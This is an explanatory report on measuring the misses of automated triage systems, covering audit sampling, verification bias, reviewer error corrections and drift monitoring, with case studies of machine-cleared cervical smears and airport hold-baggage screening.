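In a random audit, reviewers spend most of their time on cases that are almost certainly normal. In a directed audit, they sample more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose there are 100 misses among 100,000 cleared cases, with 80 in the 10,000 cases scored nearest the referral threshold and 20 in the other 90,000. If reviewers check 5,000 cases from each group, they can expect to find 40 misses near the threshold and about one elsewhere, compared with about 10 in a random audit of 10,000 cases.

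Taken at face value, 41 misses in 10,000 cases would be a miss rate of 0.41%, four times the true figure. The service can correct this by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Reviewers checked half of the cases near the threshold, so each counts as two. They checked one in 18 of the others, so each of those counts as 18. On average,

(40 × 2) + (1.11 × 18) ≈ 100 misses

The weighted estimate is also more precise than the one from the random audit, with a standard deviation of about 20 misses instead of 30. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring cases. In about one audit in three, the reviewers will find no misses there, and each miss they find adds 18 to the estimate.

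If the reviewers spent all their time near the threshold, they would find all 80 misses there but learn nothing about confident mistakes, such as the tumour with the very low score described earlier. Confident mistakes could rise from 20 to 200 without changing the audit's results. A directed audit therefore also needs some random checks across all cleared cases.

The scores used to form the groups do not need to be calibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped language models' answers to exam questions by the models' reported confidence, sampled at random within each group and weighted the results by group size. The estimates were accurate even though the models were often badly overconfident. How the checks were divided among the groups mattered more. With 200 checks on one model, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when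 the checks were split equally and 2.5 points when they were split in proportion to group size. An equal split works in the triage example only because the smaller group contains most of the misses.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine the audit with the referral threshold. People review every case in which the AI's confidence is too low and spot-check a fixed share of the rest. An error found in a spot check raises the confidence the AI needs, and an error found among the low-confidence cases lowers it slightly. The method aims to let only a chosen share of the AI's errors escape review. The actual share, averaged over chance, differs from the target by at most

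(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / number of errors

This bound holds for any data. With a step size of 0.1 and a spot-check rate of 5%, its numerator is 30, so the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points if the AI makes 30,000 errors, but could be 30 points if it makes 100. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and their tests on unsafe chatbot responses used collections in which 21% and 30% were unsafe. They also offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all cases. For 100,000 cases, its margin would be 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough for a screening service to use.

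### Using predictions for the cases nobody reviews

A service can also use a second model to estimate how likely each cleared case is to be a miss. Suppose its probabilities for all 100,000 cleared cases add up to 70. For the random 10% that people review, they add up to 7, but the reviewers find 10 misses. The model is three short in 10,000 cases, which scales to 30 in 100,000, so the service adds 30 to the 70 and estimates 100 misses.

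This method is called prediction-powered inference. The reviewed cases correct for any bias in the model, so the result is not biased. If the model predicts misses well, the correction varies less from sample to sample than a simple count of misses does, and the service needs fewer reviews.

The gain may be tiny when misses are rare. In the directed audit above, a case near the threshold is 36 times as likely to be a miss as one further away, but more than 99% of the cases near the threshold are still correctly cleared. If the service used nearness to the threshold only to predict misses, it would therefore reduce the variance of the random audit's estimate by about 0.5%. Using it to choose which cases to review cuts the variance by more than half.

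*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses the monitoring of medical AI, where confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain. It notes that the earlier methods it discusses give every case the same chance of being chosen for labelling. The calculation above suggests that, for triage, changing how cases are chosen would help more than improving the predictions.

### When nobody checks the truth

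Doctors rarely biopsy people with normal results, so a study that includes only people with a confirmed diagnosis has verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer that leads to a biopsy only above a certain level.

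Counting only the X-rayed students greatly overstated sensitivity in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (2026), which used an AI-assisted system to screen students for a sideways curve of the spine. All 185 students with positive results had X-rays, and 160 of them had the condition. Of the 4,841 with negative results, a random 300 had X-rays, and two had the condition. Sensitivity among the X-rayed students was therefore 160 out of 162, or 98.8%. But each of the 300 represented about 16 students, so the two misses represented about 32, and the corrected sensitivity was 83.2%. The miss rate among students with negative results was 0.7% either way.

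Begg and Greenes proposed a correction of this kind in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, researchers calculate, for each test result, the proportion of checked people who have the condition, then apply it to unchecked people with the same result. The method assumes that checked and unchecked people with the same result are otherwise alike. A random audit makes this true on average, but it would be false if, for instance, only students with back pain had X-rays.

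Even after a random audit, the corrected sensitivity can be very uncertain. Two misses among 300 audited students are compatible with about 4 to 116 among all 4,841, which would put the sensitivity between about 58% and 98%. The study of correction methods that uses the PSA example concludes that these methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives. A good triage system will normally have few, so the service using it should publish the range as well as the corrected figure.

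Tuberculosis programmes that use AI to read chest X-rays often test few of the people the AI clears. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) argues that these programmes cannot show that a negative result is safe. It describes a survey in Lesotho in which estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers accounted for people whose tuberculosis status was unconfirmed.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

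If reviewers recognise only 80% of misses, they will find eight in the 10% audit instead of 10, and the service will estimate 80 misses a year instead of 100. False alarms can distort the estimate more. If reviewers also mistake 0.1% of the correctly cleared cases for misses, they add about 10 false alarms to the eight real misses, and the estimate rises to 180.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors in 1978:

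true miss rate = (observed miss rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity and specificity describe the reviewers. With an observed miss rate of 0.18%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the service believed its reviewers' specificity was 99.8%, the formula would give a negative miss rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain the correction can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV with a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

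A triage service can largely avoid this problem by sending every apparent miss, only 18 cases in the example, to an expert panel or for a further test. Once the false alarms have been removed, the service needs to correct only for the reviewers' sensitivity. It can measure this by hiding cases known to have the condition among those under review, a method called seeded testing that airports also use for baggage screening. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50 seeded cases, their sensitivity is probably between 66% and 90%. The seeded cases must be as difficult as real misses, since a case that software overlooks may also be harder than usual for a person.

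A second AI could review cases more cheaply, but people would still have to measure its errors. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one language model judged another's answers. On a text-based exam, only six pairings needed fewer human checks than having people review a random sample of answers directly, and on an exam with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have needed four times as many human checks as direct review. A judge that accepts nearly every answer looks accurate when most answers are right. The imbalance is much greater in triage, where the ratio of correct all-clears to misses is far higher than the ratio of right to wrong answers in an exam.

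*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar trouble measuring an automated scanner's sensitivity. The study deliberately included many cases that the scanner had flagged, but still struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, so its estimates of sensitivity had wide ranges.

### Errors concentrated in one place

Suppose the 100,000 cleared cases come from 50 clinics of equal size. One clinic buys a camera that the software handles badly, and its misses rise from two a year to 40. This raises the total from 100 to 138, and the alarm at 16 has only about a 31% chance of going off.

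The same audit is much more useful if the service counts misses separately for each clinic. Reviewers check about 200 cases from each clinic and would normally expect to find 0.2 misses, but at the clinic with the new camera they can expect four. If three misses at any one clinic trigger an alarm, the service has a 76% chance of detecting the problem. Across all 50 clinics, the chance of a false alarm in a normal year is about 6%.

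This works only if the sample includes every clinic. Auditing every cleared case at five clinics chosen at random also covers 10% of cases, but it has a 90% chance of missing the clinic with the faulty camera.

Small groups of patients cause a similar difficulty. If a group makes up 2% of cleared cases, a random audit of 10,000 includes about 200 of its members. Even if none of them is a miss, the upper limit on the group's miss rate is 1.5%. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which examines audits of released data, calculates that finding 500 members of a group this size may require screening about 25,000 records. If the service already records who belongs to the group, it can sample from the group directly and weight the results to calculate the overall miss rate.

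### Monitoring over time and after updates

A yearly count can be slow to reveal a problem that began in January. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from an expected value and signals a possible change when the total passes a limit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends CUSUM for detecting subtle, gradual changes.

In the 10% audit, reviewers normally find about 0.83 misses a month, or twice that if the miss rate doubles. Each month the service adds the number of misses found to a running total and subtracts 1.2. If the total falls below zero, the service resets it to zero so that a run of good months doesn't offset later misses. Because 1.2 lies between the normal and doubled rates, the total tends to stay near zero at the normal rate and climb after the rate doubles.

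Suppose reviewers find 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3 misses in the seven months after a faulty update. The running total, which adds each month's misses and subtracts 1.2, goes from 0.8 to 0.6, 2.4, 3.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 5.6. With a limit of 4, it triggers an alarm in the seventh month, when the yearly count is still at 14. The service should choose the limit by simulating how often the total would pass it if nothing had changed.

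A service can also track the share of cases the software clears each day without reviewing any of them. A jump from 60% to 65% after an update needs an explanation, although it does not prove that misses have risen. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues say in the paper that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and cite a 2021 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after launch.

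An update also makes earlier audits less relevant, because they measured a different version. At 10,000 reviews a year, the service needs about 110 days to collect 3,000 clean cases. If the supplier updates the software every three months, no version will have enough clean cases to support a limit of 0.1%. The service can review more cases at first and fewer later, as Utah does in its phased review of automated prescription renewals.

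The service can also use silent running, in which the new version scores live cases while the old one still makes the decisions. Extra misses can come only from cases that the old version refers and the new one would clear, and people already read all of those. Suppose there are 3,000 such cases, and the readers find the condition in six. The new version would then miss at most six more cases than the old one over that period, and fewer if it also refers some people whom the old one missed. This figure requires no extra reading, but it depends on the readers being right. It covers only the change in software, so the service still needs a new random audit after a change of cameras or patients.

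## Cervical smears cleared by machine since the 1990s

Cervical screening is an early case of a regulator letting a machine clear medical samples without human review. A smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. Laboratory workers called screeners search it under a microscope for abnormal cells, which can develop into cancer over several years if untreated. More than nine in ten smears are normal, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began letting laboratories report some smears as normal without a screener reading them.

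### Rescreening one negative smear in ten

American laboratories already had to audit their human screeners when machines began clearing smears in the 1990s. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked screeners, some paid by the slide, were missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year. The federal rules that implement CLIA (42 CFR 493.1274) require a laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the cases its screeners read as negative.

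The sample must include negative cases picked at random and, where possible, cases from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will pick. The laboratory must finish the second reading of the sampled slides before it reports their results, so the audit can still help the women in the sample.

The usual criticism of the rule is that a random 10% sample contains only about a tenth of the misses, so it cannot help most of the women screeners wrongly cleared. Rescreening also cannot help a woman whose abnormal cells never reached the slide. According to *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, a single smear test misses between 30% and 70% of precancerous changes of any grade, although some of these would disappear without treatment.

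English laboratories gave every negative slide a quick second review of about 90 seconds. In *MAVARIC*, a trial in Manchester (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), this review evidently caught 15 smears with moderate or worse changes that the first screener had passed as negative. A random 10% sample of the negative slides would have included one or two of them.

A laboratory can find more misses with the same effort by choosing more carefully which slides to rescreen. The New York State Department of Health (2016) proposed a standard calling for "targeted" re-examination of at least 10% of negative slides. By then, a machine that chose the slides had been on sale for two decades.

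### AutoPap as auditor and as first reader

NeoPath, of Redmond, Washington, applied to the FDA in February 1995 for approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System (Federal Register, 1996). The FDA approved it that September for quality control only. Screeners still read every slide, and AutoPap picked out negative ones for a second reading.

NeoPath then asked for permission to use the machine before any screener had looked at the slides. In September 1996 the FDA's advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath came back with data from about 31,500 slides, which it said showed AutoPap to be statistically superior to current practice at identifying a range of atypical smears, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended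 for Primary Screening* reports that the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998 (FDA record on Beudamed).

*FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, reported that the main study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and found fewer false negatives and false positives than standard practice at the time. Those results are for the machine and the screeners together, so they do not show how many of the slides the machine cleared were abnormal.

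AutoPap scanned each slide and ranked it by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. According to the FDA's approval statement for a later version, which PubAnnotation reproduces, the machine identifies up to 25% of the slides it can process as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could report the first group as negative and archive them unread. Screeners read all the others, and a high-scoring slide that the first screener thought normal went to a second screener.

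The ranking works well for the 15% review, which is a directed audit. In Kitchener and colleagues' routine samples, the women whose slides ranked in the top 14% had 68% of the changes serious enough to treat. A random 14% of slides would account for about 14% of those changes. The advantage may be smaller for changes that screeners overlook, since a slide that is hard for a person to read may also get a lower score.

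However, this audit checks only the screeners. The machine archives the slides with the lowest scores and sends those with the highest scores for rescreening, so the second review never includes a slide that the machine has cleared. The CLIA rule does not obviously fill the gap, because as worded it covers cases that a qualified person has read as negative. The FDA had therefore approved autonomous triage for up to a quarter of slides, with neither rule requiring an audit of the cleared cases. The 25% cap on cleared slides also does not limit the miss rate among them.

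### The Manchester trial

After a merger and a sale, AutoPap became the BD FocalPoint. Its makers added a microscope that takes the screener to the ten areas of the slide, or fields of view, where the machine has found the most suspicious cells. The screener reads the whole slide only if any of the ten looks abnormal. A rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System, shows 22 fields but does not rank slides or clear any.

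MAVARIC compared this guided reading with ordinary reading. Between March 2006 and February 2009, the researchers collected 73,266 samples, nearly all from women aged 25 to 64 in Greater Manchester, and included 72,837. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to ordinary reading only and 48,271 to both methods. In the second group, one screener did the guided reading without marking the glass. The slide then went back into the normal workload, where the next screener did not know whether anyone had already read it.

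The worse of the two results determined each woman's follow-up. Women with high-grade changes went for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Those with low-grade changes usually had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and went for colposcopy if it was positive. The main outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous changes of grade 2 or 3 on a three-grade scale. Doctors treat precancerous changes of these two grades.

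Doctors found CIN2+ in 707 women in the group with two readings. Both methods had picked up 577 of them, ordinary reading alone 83, guided reading alone 31 and neither 16. Guided reading found 608 cases and ordinary reading 660, so the sensitivity of guided reading relative to ordinary reading was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The true sensitivity of either method is unknown, because women with two negative readings did not normally have a colposcopy.

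If ordinary reading finds 79% of cases, as an earlier estimate suggests, guided reading finds 6.3 percentage points fewer. Kitchener and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of five points would be too much. Although guided reading had a slightly higher specificity (97.3% compared with 96.8%) and let screeners read 60–80% more slides a day, the researchers recommended against introducing it.

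### Slides marked for no further review

The result was much better for the slides that FocalPoint would have cleared. FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides, or 22%, as needing no further review. Screeners in the trial also read these slides in the ordinary way, so the researchers could count the disease that archiving them would have missed. The table shows results for routine screening samples, with the least suspicious slides first.

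| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | Women with CIN2+ | Per 1,000 slides | Share of all CIN2+ missed by archiving this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Lowest fifth of the rest | 2,910 | 9 | 3.1 | 5.0% |
| Next fifth | 2,745 | 12 | 4.4 | 10.4% |
| Middle fifth | 2,717 | 20 | 7.4 | 19.4% |
| Next fifth | 2,708 | 27 | 10.0 | 31.5% |
| Highest fifth | 2,411 | 152 | 63.0 | 100% |

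If the laboratory had archived the same number of slides at random, it would have missed about 48 cases instead of two. The table also shows that a looser threshold, with the next group archived as well, would raise the share of slides cleared from 22% to 39% and the number of missed cases from two to 11.

Screeners would have to read 1,870 of the slides marked for no further review to find one woman with CIN2+. That would take over 200 hours at the eight or nine slides an hour that the trial's workload survey recorded. In the next group, they would have to read 323 slides to find one. Under the rule for setting thresholds, a laboratory that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 readings, for example, should therefore archive the first group and read the second.

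Two misses are too few for a precise estimate and are compatible with a true loss of anywhere from 0.1% to about 3% of CIN2+. The count would also leave out most disease that both FocalPoint and the screeners overlooked. The trial shows fairly well how much worse archiving is than having a person read those slides, but not how many of the archived slides came from women with disease. Kitchener and colleagues recommended following up the women for three years to find out.

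The good result also applies only to routine samples. The other slides included samples from colposcopy clinics. FocalPoint marked 829 of these other slides for no further review, and eight of the 829 came from women with CIN2+, a miss rate of about 1%, or 18 times the rate in routine samples. Higher prevalence explains only a small part of the difference, because CIN2+ was about twice as common in this group. FocalPoint would have cleared 8% of the group's CIN2+ cases, compared with 0.9% in routine samples. The FDA had recommended using the no-review option only on routine slides, and these figures support that restriction.

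A quick human check of the archived slides would have added little safety. Reviewers looked briefly at every slide and judged 26 to be abnormal, but none of those women had anything worse than the mildest grade of precancer. The review missed all four women who had the highest grade or cancer. At 90 seconds a slide, it would have taken about 114 hours.

This casts doubt on an earlier, more favourable estimate that 99.99% of AutoPap's all-clears were correct. The estimate, cited by Kitchener and colleagues, came from a study by Bulgaresi and others of 24,503 slides that AutoPap had marked for no further review. That study also relied on rapid review to find the abnormal slides, and only about half of the women asked to repeat the test did so. A study by Troni and others used a better check, the woman's next smear. It followed 33,646 women with negative results, some from AutoPap-assisted screening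 and some from ordinary reading, and found no significant difference in CIN2+ between the two groups among the 30,658 who returned.

### Why guided reading did worse

FocalPoint's ranking only had to put normal slides at the bottom. Guided reading also required the machine to find the right cells on the remaining slides and the screener to recognise them from a few fields. Most of the loss came from screeners not recognising the cells.

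Reviewers re-examined 61 cases of CIN2+ that ordinary reading had caught and guided reading had missed. In 46 cases, the machine had displayed fields containing the abnormal cells, but the screener had misjudged or overlooked them. In the other 15, the machine had not shown the abnormal cells, and FocalPoint had marked six of those slides for no further review.

The reviewers looked for the causes of 39 of the screeners' errors. Nine slides had few cells, seven had the abnormal cells at the edge of a field, and six had dark, crowded clumps that were hard to interpret. They found no cause for another nine. In ordinary reading the fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one will be nearer the middle of the next. The screener can also judge doubtful cells against the rest of the slide. Several screeners found guided reading more monotonous, which may have made them less vigilant.

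On routine FocalPoint slides, guided reading found 187 cases of CIN2+ and ordinary reading found 207, a net loss of 20. If laboratories had used FocalPoint only to archive slides and had screeners read the others in full, they would have lost two. This would have saved less time than guided reading, since screeners would still have read 78% of the slides in full. Kitchener and colleagues rejected guided reading but thought archiving slides without review deserved further consideration.

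### HPV testing and newer AI

Screening programmes then began to replace the smear with an HPV test as the first test. In April 2014 the FDA approved Roche's cobas HPV test for this purpose in women aged 25 and over, as Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST* records. It was the first HPV test approved for this use, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. England made HPV testing its first test in 2019. Laboratories there now examine cells only if the woman has the virus, so most women get their all-clear from an automated chemical test without anyone looking at their cells.

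This removes most of the normal smears that FocalPoint was good at clearing, and makes the remaining smears riskier to clear. In routine samples, women whose slides were marked "no further review" had about 1/24 the odds of CIN2+ of the sample as a whole. If 10% of women with HPV have CIN2+ and the mark is just as informative for them, the miss rate among cleared slides would be about 0.45%, more than eight times the rate in MAVARIC. Kitchener and colleagues recommended testing the option in women with HPV before anyone relied on it.

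FocalPoint's approval was still active in July 2022, when the FDA accepted a change of supplier for one component, according to Beudamed. But cytology has largely moved towards using computers to help a person read smears. The Dutch programme, which also tests for HPV first, has used computer-assisted screening for about 10–20% of its smears since July 2023, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*. Technicians there can stop after 22 normal fields. This resembles the guided reading that did worse in Manchester, though a screener who knows a woman has HPV may look more carefully.

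Newer systems apply AI to digital images of the whole slide. The FDA describes the algorithm in Hologic's Genius system as assisting in the review of these images, which means a person still reviews every case.

The case for going further rests partly on *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women. AI-assisted reading was more sensitive to CIN2+ than manual reading, the opposite of the MAVARIC result. Cytologists also agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal results, and the study suggests that AI could exclude most women with normal smears. That agreement rate could still mean nearly 1,000 disagreements per 100,000 normal results. It is also little better than the 98.7% accuracy achieved by calling every routine slide in the table free of CIN2+.

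A laboratory that wanted to use newer software in 2026 to clear smears without a human reading them would need a stricter test. Screeners would fully read the slides that the software would clear, and the women who gave those smears would have colposcopy or long follow-up. If the laboratory now reads smears only from women with HPV, it would have to run the test on smears from those women.

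## Airport hold baggage

Hold baggage is the luggage passengers hand over at check-in. At large airports, machines called explosive detection systems (EDS) scan it for bombs. If the machine raises no alarm, the bag normally goes to the aircraft without anyone looking at its image. *“Stand-Alone” Baggage Screening System Schematic*, from the American Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes networks of these machines that handle thousands of bags an hour at busy airports.

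Airports almost never have a real bomb to find, so they have to test their machines and staff with artificial threats. A cervical screening laboratory, by contrast, can find some of its missed cases by re-reading cleared slides or following up the women tested.

### From the scanner to a hand search

At level 1, the bag goes through a CT scanner, which uses X-rays to build cross-sectional images. Software searches the images for possible explosives and either clears the bag or raises an alarm. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, also requires the machine to raise an alarm if an item in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives, or if the contents are too dense to analyse. Airports therefore refer bags that the machine cannot read, and clinics should do the same with blurred photographs.

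At level 2, an operator looks at the image of the rejected bag and can overrule the alarm. If the operator cannot clear the bag, it goes to level 3, where staff may open it or test it for traces of explosive. A bomb disposal team deals with any bag they cannot clear. If a screener cannot decide whether a bag contains a prohibited article, the European Commission requires the airport to reject the bag or screen it again.

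Airports can automate level 2 as well. The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) advertises a machine that uses X-ray diffraction to identify the material that caused an alarm. One machine can then clear a bag that another has rejected, without a person seeing it.

Detection rates for hold baggage are not public. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives detection rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for one class of machines that look for explosives in cabin bags. At those false alarm rates, a machine that scanned 10,000 harmless bags would refer 600 to 2,000 of them and clear the rest. Hold baggage machines have to meet different standards, so their rates may be quite different.

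The European rules require an EDS to detect "specified and higher individual quantities" of explosive, but the public text does not name the materials or the amounts. The detailed requirements are in a separate Commission decision, and national authorities give manufacturers the classified information only if they need it. Publishing the requirements could help an attacker, but secrecy prevents passengers and independent researchers from judging whether the required detection rate is high enough.

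### Why opening cleared bags cannot measure misses

Suppose an airport clears 10 million bags a year, and staff open a random 10,000 of them and find no bombs. By the rule of three, the airport can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of its cleared bags contain a bomb, which allows for up to 3,000 bombs a year. To lower that limit to one bag in 100 million, staff would have to open 300 million bags, every bag the airport clears in 30 years, and find no bombs.

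Even that would not show that the scanner works, because bombs may be rarer still. If one bag in a billion contained a bomb, a broken scanner that cleared every bag would miss only one bomb per billion bags. Staff who opened 300 million of those bags would have about a 74% chance of finding no bombs, and they would also find none if the scanner were perfect. The airport needs to know the scanner's sensitivity, which it can measure only with bags that contain explosives or something the scanner should treat as explosive.

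### Certification with test bags

In the United States, the National Academies helped the aviation regulator develop a laboratory certification protocol that tests machines on a standard set of bags at a dedicated site. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* lists three critical measures: the probability of detection, the probability of a false alarm and the number of bags a machine can process in a given time.

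European countries share their laboratory testing through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities. A manufacturer asks for a test, and ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, which follows a common method. A management group then reviews the report. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the European Commission made this process a precondition for EU approval in January 2020, and the TSA joined as an associate in June 2025. Equipment that passes the test still needs approval, which is the responsibility of each country's aviation authority.

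The rule of three is useful here because every test bag contains a threat. If a machine raised an alarm for all 300 bags in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for threats like those would be 1%. If it caught 180 out of 200, its sensitivity would probably be between 85% and 94%. These numbers are invented, because ECAC sends the test reports to its member states in confidence and publishes only which equipment has passed.

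A pass applies to a particular combination of hardware and software. ECAC's July 2026 list of hold baggage equipment has separate entries, dated July 2025 and February 2026, for two versions of the detection algorithm in the same Analogic scanner (ECAC, 2026). This is stricter than letting a supplier rely on the old result after updating an algorithm.

Testing every version takes time. In a 2025 draft regulation, the European Commission proposed postponing a deadline for upgrading the algorithms in trace detectors, which analyse particles or vapour, by at least a year because laboratories had not finished testing the algorithms. Making airports wait for test results can reduce the harm from a faulty algorithm, but it also delays improvements.

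### Routine checks and covert tests

A laboratory cannot certify that a particular scanner will still work after three years at an airport, so the European Commission requires routine testing of each piece of security equipment. Staff can run a test piece with known properties through the scanner and check that it raises an alarm. If there is no alarm, a detector has failed or someone has changed a setting, but an alarm shows only that the scanner still detects that test piece.

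In a covert test, authorised testers send a simulated threat through normal screening without warning the staff. This can test the scanner, the operator and the hand search together. An airport can run only a limited number of these tests, so the results are imprecise. If staff and machines catch 18 of 20 simulated threats, the true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95% for baggage screeners. The figure goes back to 2015 press reports about covert tests at American passenger checkpoints, so it is not an estimate of how often hold baggage scanners miss explosives. Testers may also choose difficult cases to expose weaknesses, so even a reliable count might not give an average miss rate.

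### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This is a drawback of having a person look at every image instead of letting machines clear bags.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images, depending on the condition. In the 1% condition, each person searched 2,000 images, about 20 of which contained a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%. They were also much quicker to decide correctly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

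Wolfe and others repeated the comparison in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of baggage. The miss rate was 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave newly trained American screeners five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the result gives no reason to think that training stops screeners from doing worse when threats are rare. More experienced screeners could perform differently.

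When targets are rare, people seem to change both how they search and how they decide. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they look directly at fewer objects and become less willing to report a target. This reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Some misses may simply be hasty answers. In one laboratory task, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their previous answer.

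These experiments weaken the case for having a person check every hold bag, because real bombs are far rarer than the targets in any of them. Software with a fixed threshold does not become less likely to raise an alarm after a million harmless bags. But automatic clearance does little to help the level 2 operator. If a scanner detects 90% of bombs and raises false alarms for 10% of harmless bags, a bag with an alarm has nine times the usual odds of containing a bomb. If one bag in 100 million contains a bomb, then only about one in 11 million of the bags sent to level 2 does.

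### Projecting threats onto the screen

Threat image projection gives operators more threats to find. The software adds a stored image of a threat to the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. The operator does not know in advance which images are artificial. After the operator responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the image was artificial.

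The European Commission requires threat image projection systems to let airports set the percentage of projected images and to keep each operator's results for at least 12 months. The image library must be large enough that an operator can reasonably expect not to see the same artificial bag twice in a year. If an airport projects threats into 2% of the 5,000 images an operator views, it gets about 100 tests of that operator, when it would have had none from real bombs.

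Threat image projection tests only the operators. When the scanner wrongly clears a bag, operators never see its image, so even one who catches every projected threat cannot catch that miss. The airport still needs test bags to measure the scanner's sensitivity. AutoPap's second review of cervical smears had a similar gap because it excluded slides the machine had cleared.

Projection may also make operators more alert by raising the number of threats they see. Godwin (2009) suggested that more dummy items could improve their performance, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and others tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In a breast screening study, *Comparing Breast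 Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Threats that nobody included

Routine checks, certification tests, projected images and covert tests all measure detection only of the threats that someone thought to include. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of the test items in a library of ten types, but only 20% of an eleventh type that the library lacks. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, and thousands more tests with the same ten types would only make that figure more precise.

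This matters more in security than in medicine because an attacker, unlike a tumour, may look for a way to get past the scanner. The average detection rate across a library of threats therefore does not give the chance of stopping an attack. Regulators have to keep adding new threats to the library, and they can never be sure they have included the right ones.

Operators may have trouble with unfamiliar threats too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested extra trials that used known targets and gave feedback, much like projected threats. In one experiment, people searched for two rare letters, T and O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the extra trials. People improved more on the letter they saw more often, which suggests that the benefit may not extend far beyond the targets shown.

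An earlier study found a similar limit with X-ray images of luggage. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* reports that 16 young volunteers became better at finding knives, but did not keep the improvement when the researchers changed the knives' sizes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

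An airport should therefore count projected threats by type, because an operator who catches 95% overall may be missing most examples of one rare type. Separate counts need far more tests, though. If an airport spreads 1,000 projections evenly across 100 types, each type gets only ten, and detecting all ten is still compatible with a miss rate of about 26% for that type.

### Automatic clearance of cabin bags

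At a conventional checkpoint, a person looks at every cabin bag's image, even if software helps find explosives. Some regulators now allow more automation. In 2023, the European Commission added software that detects prohibited items to its permitted screening methods, provided airports use it with an explosive detection system (EDS).

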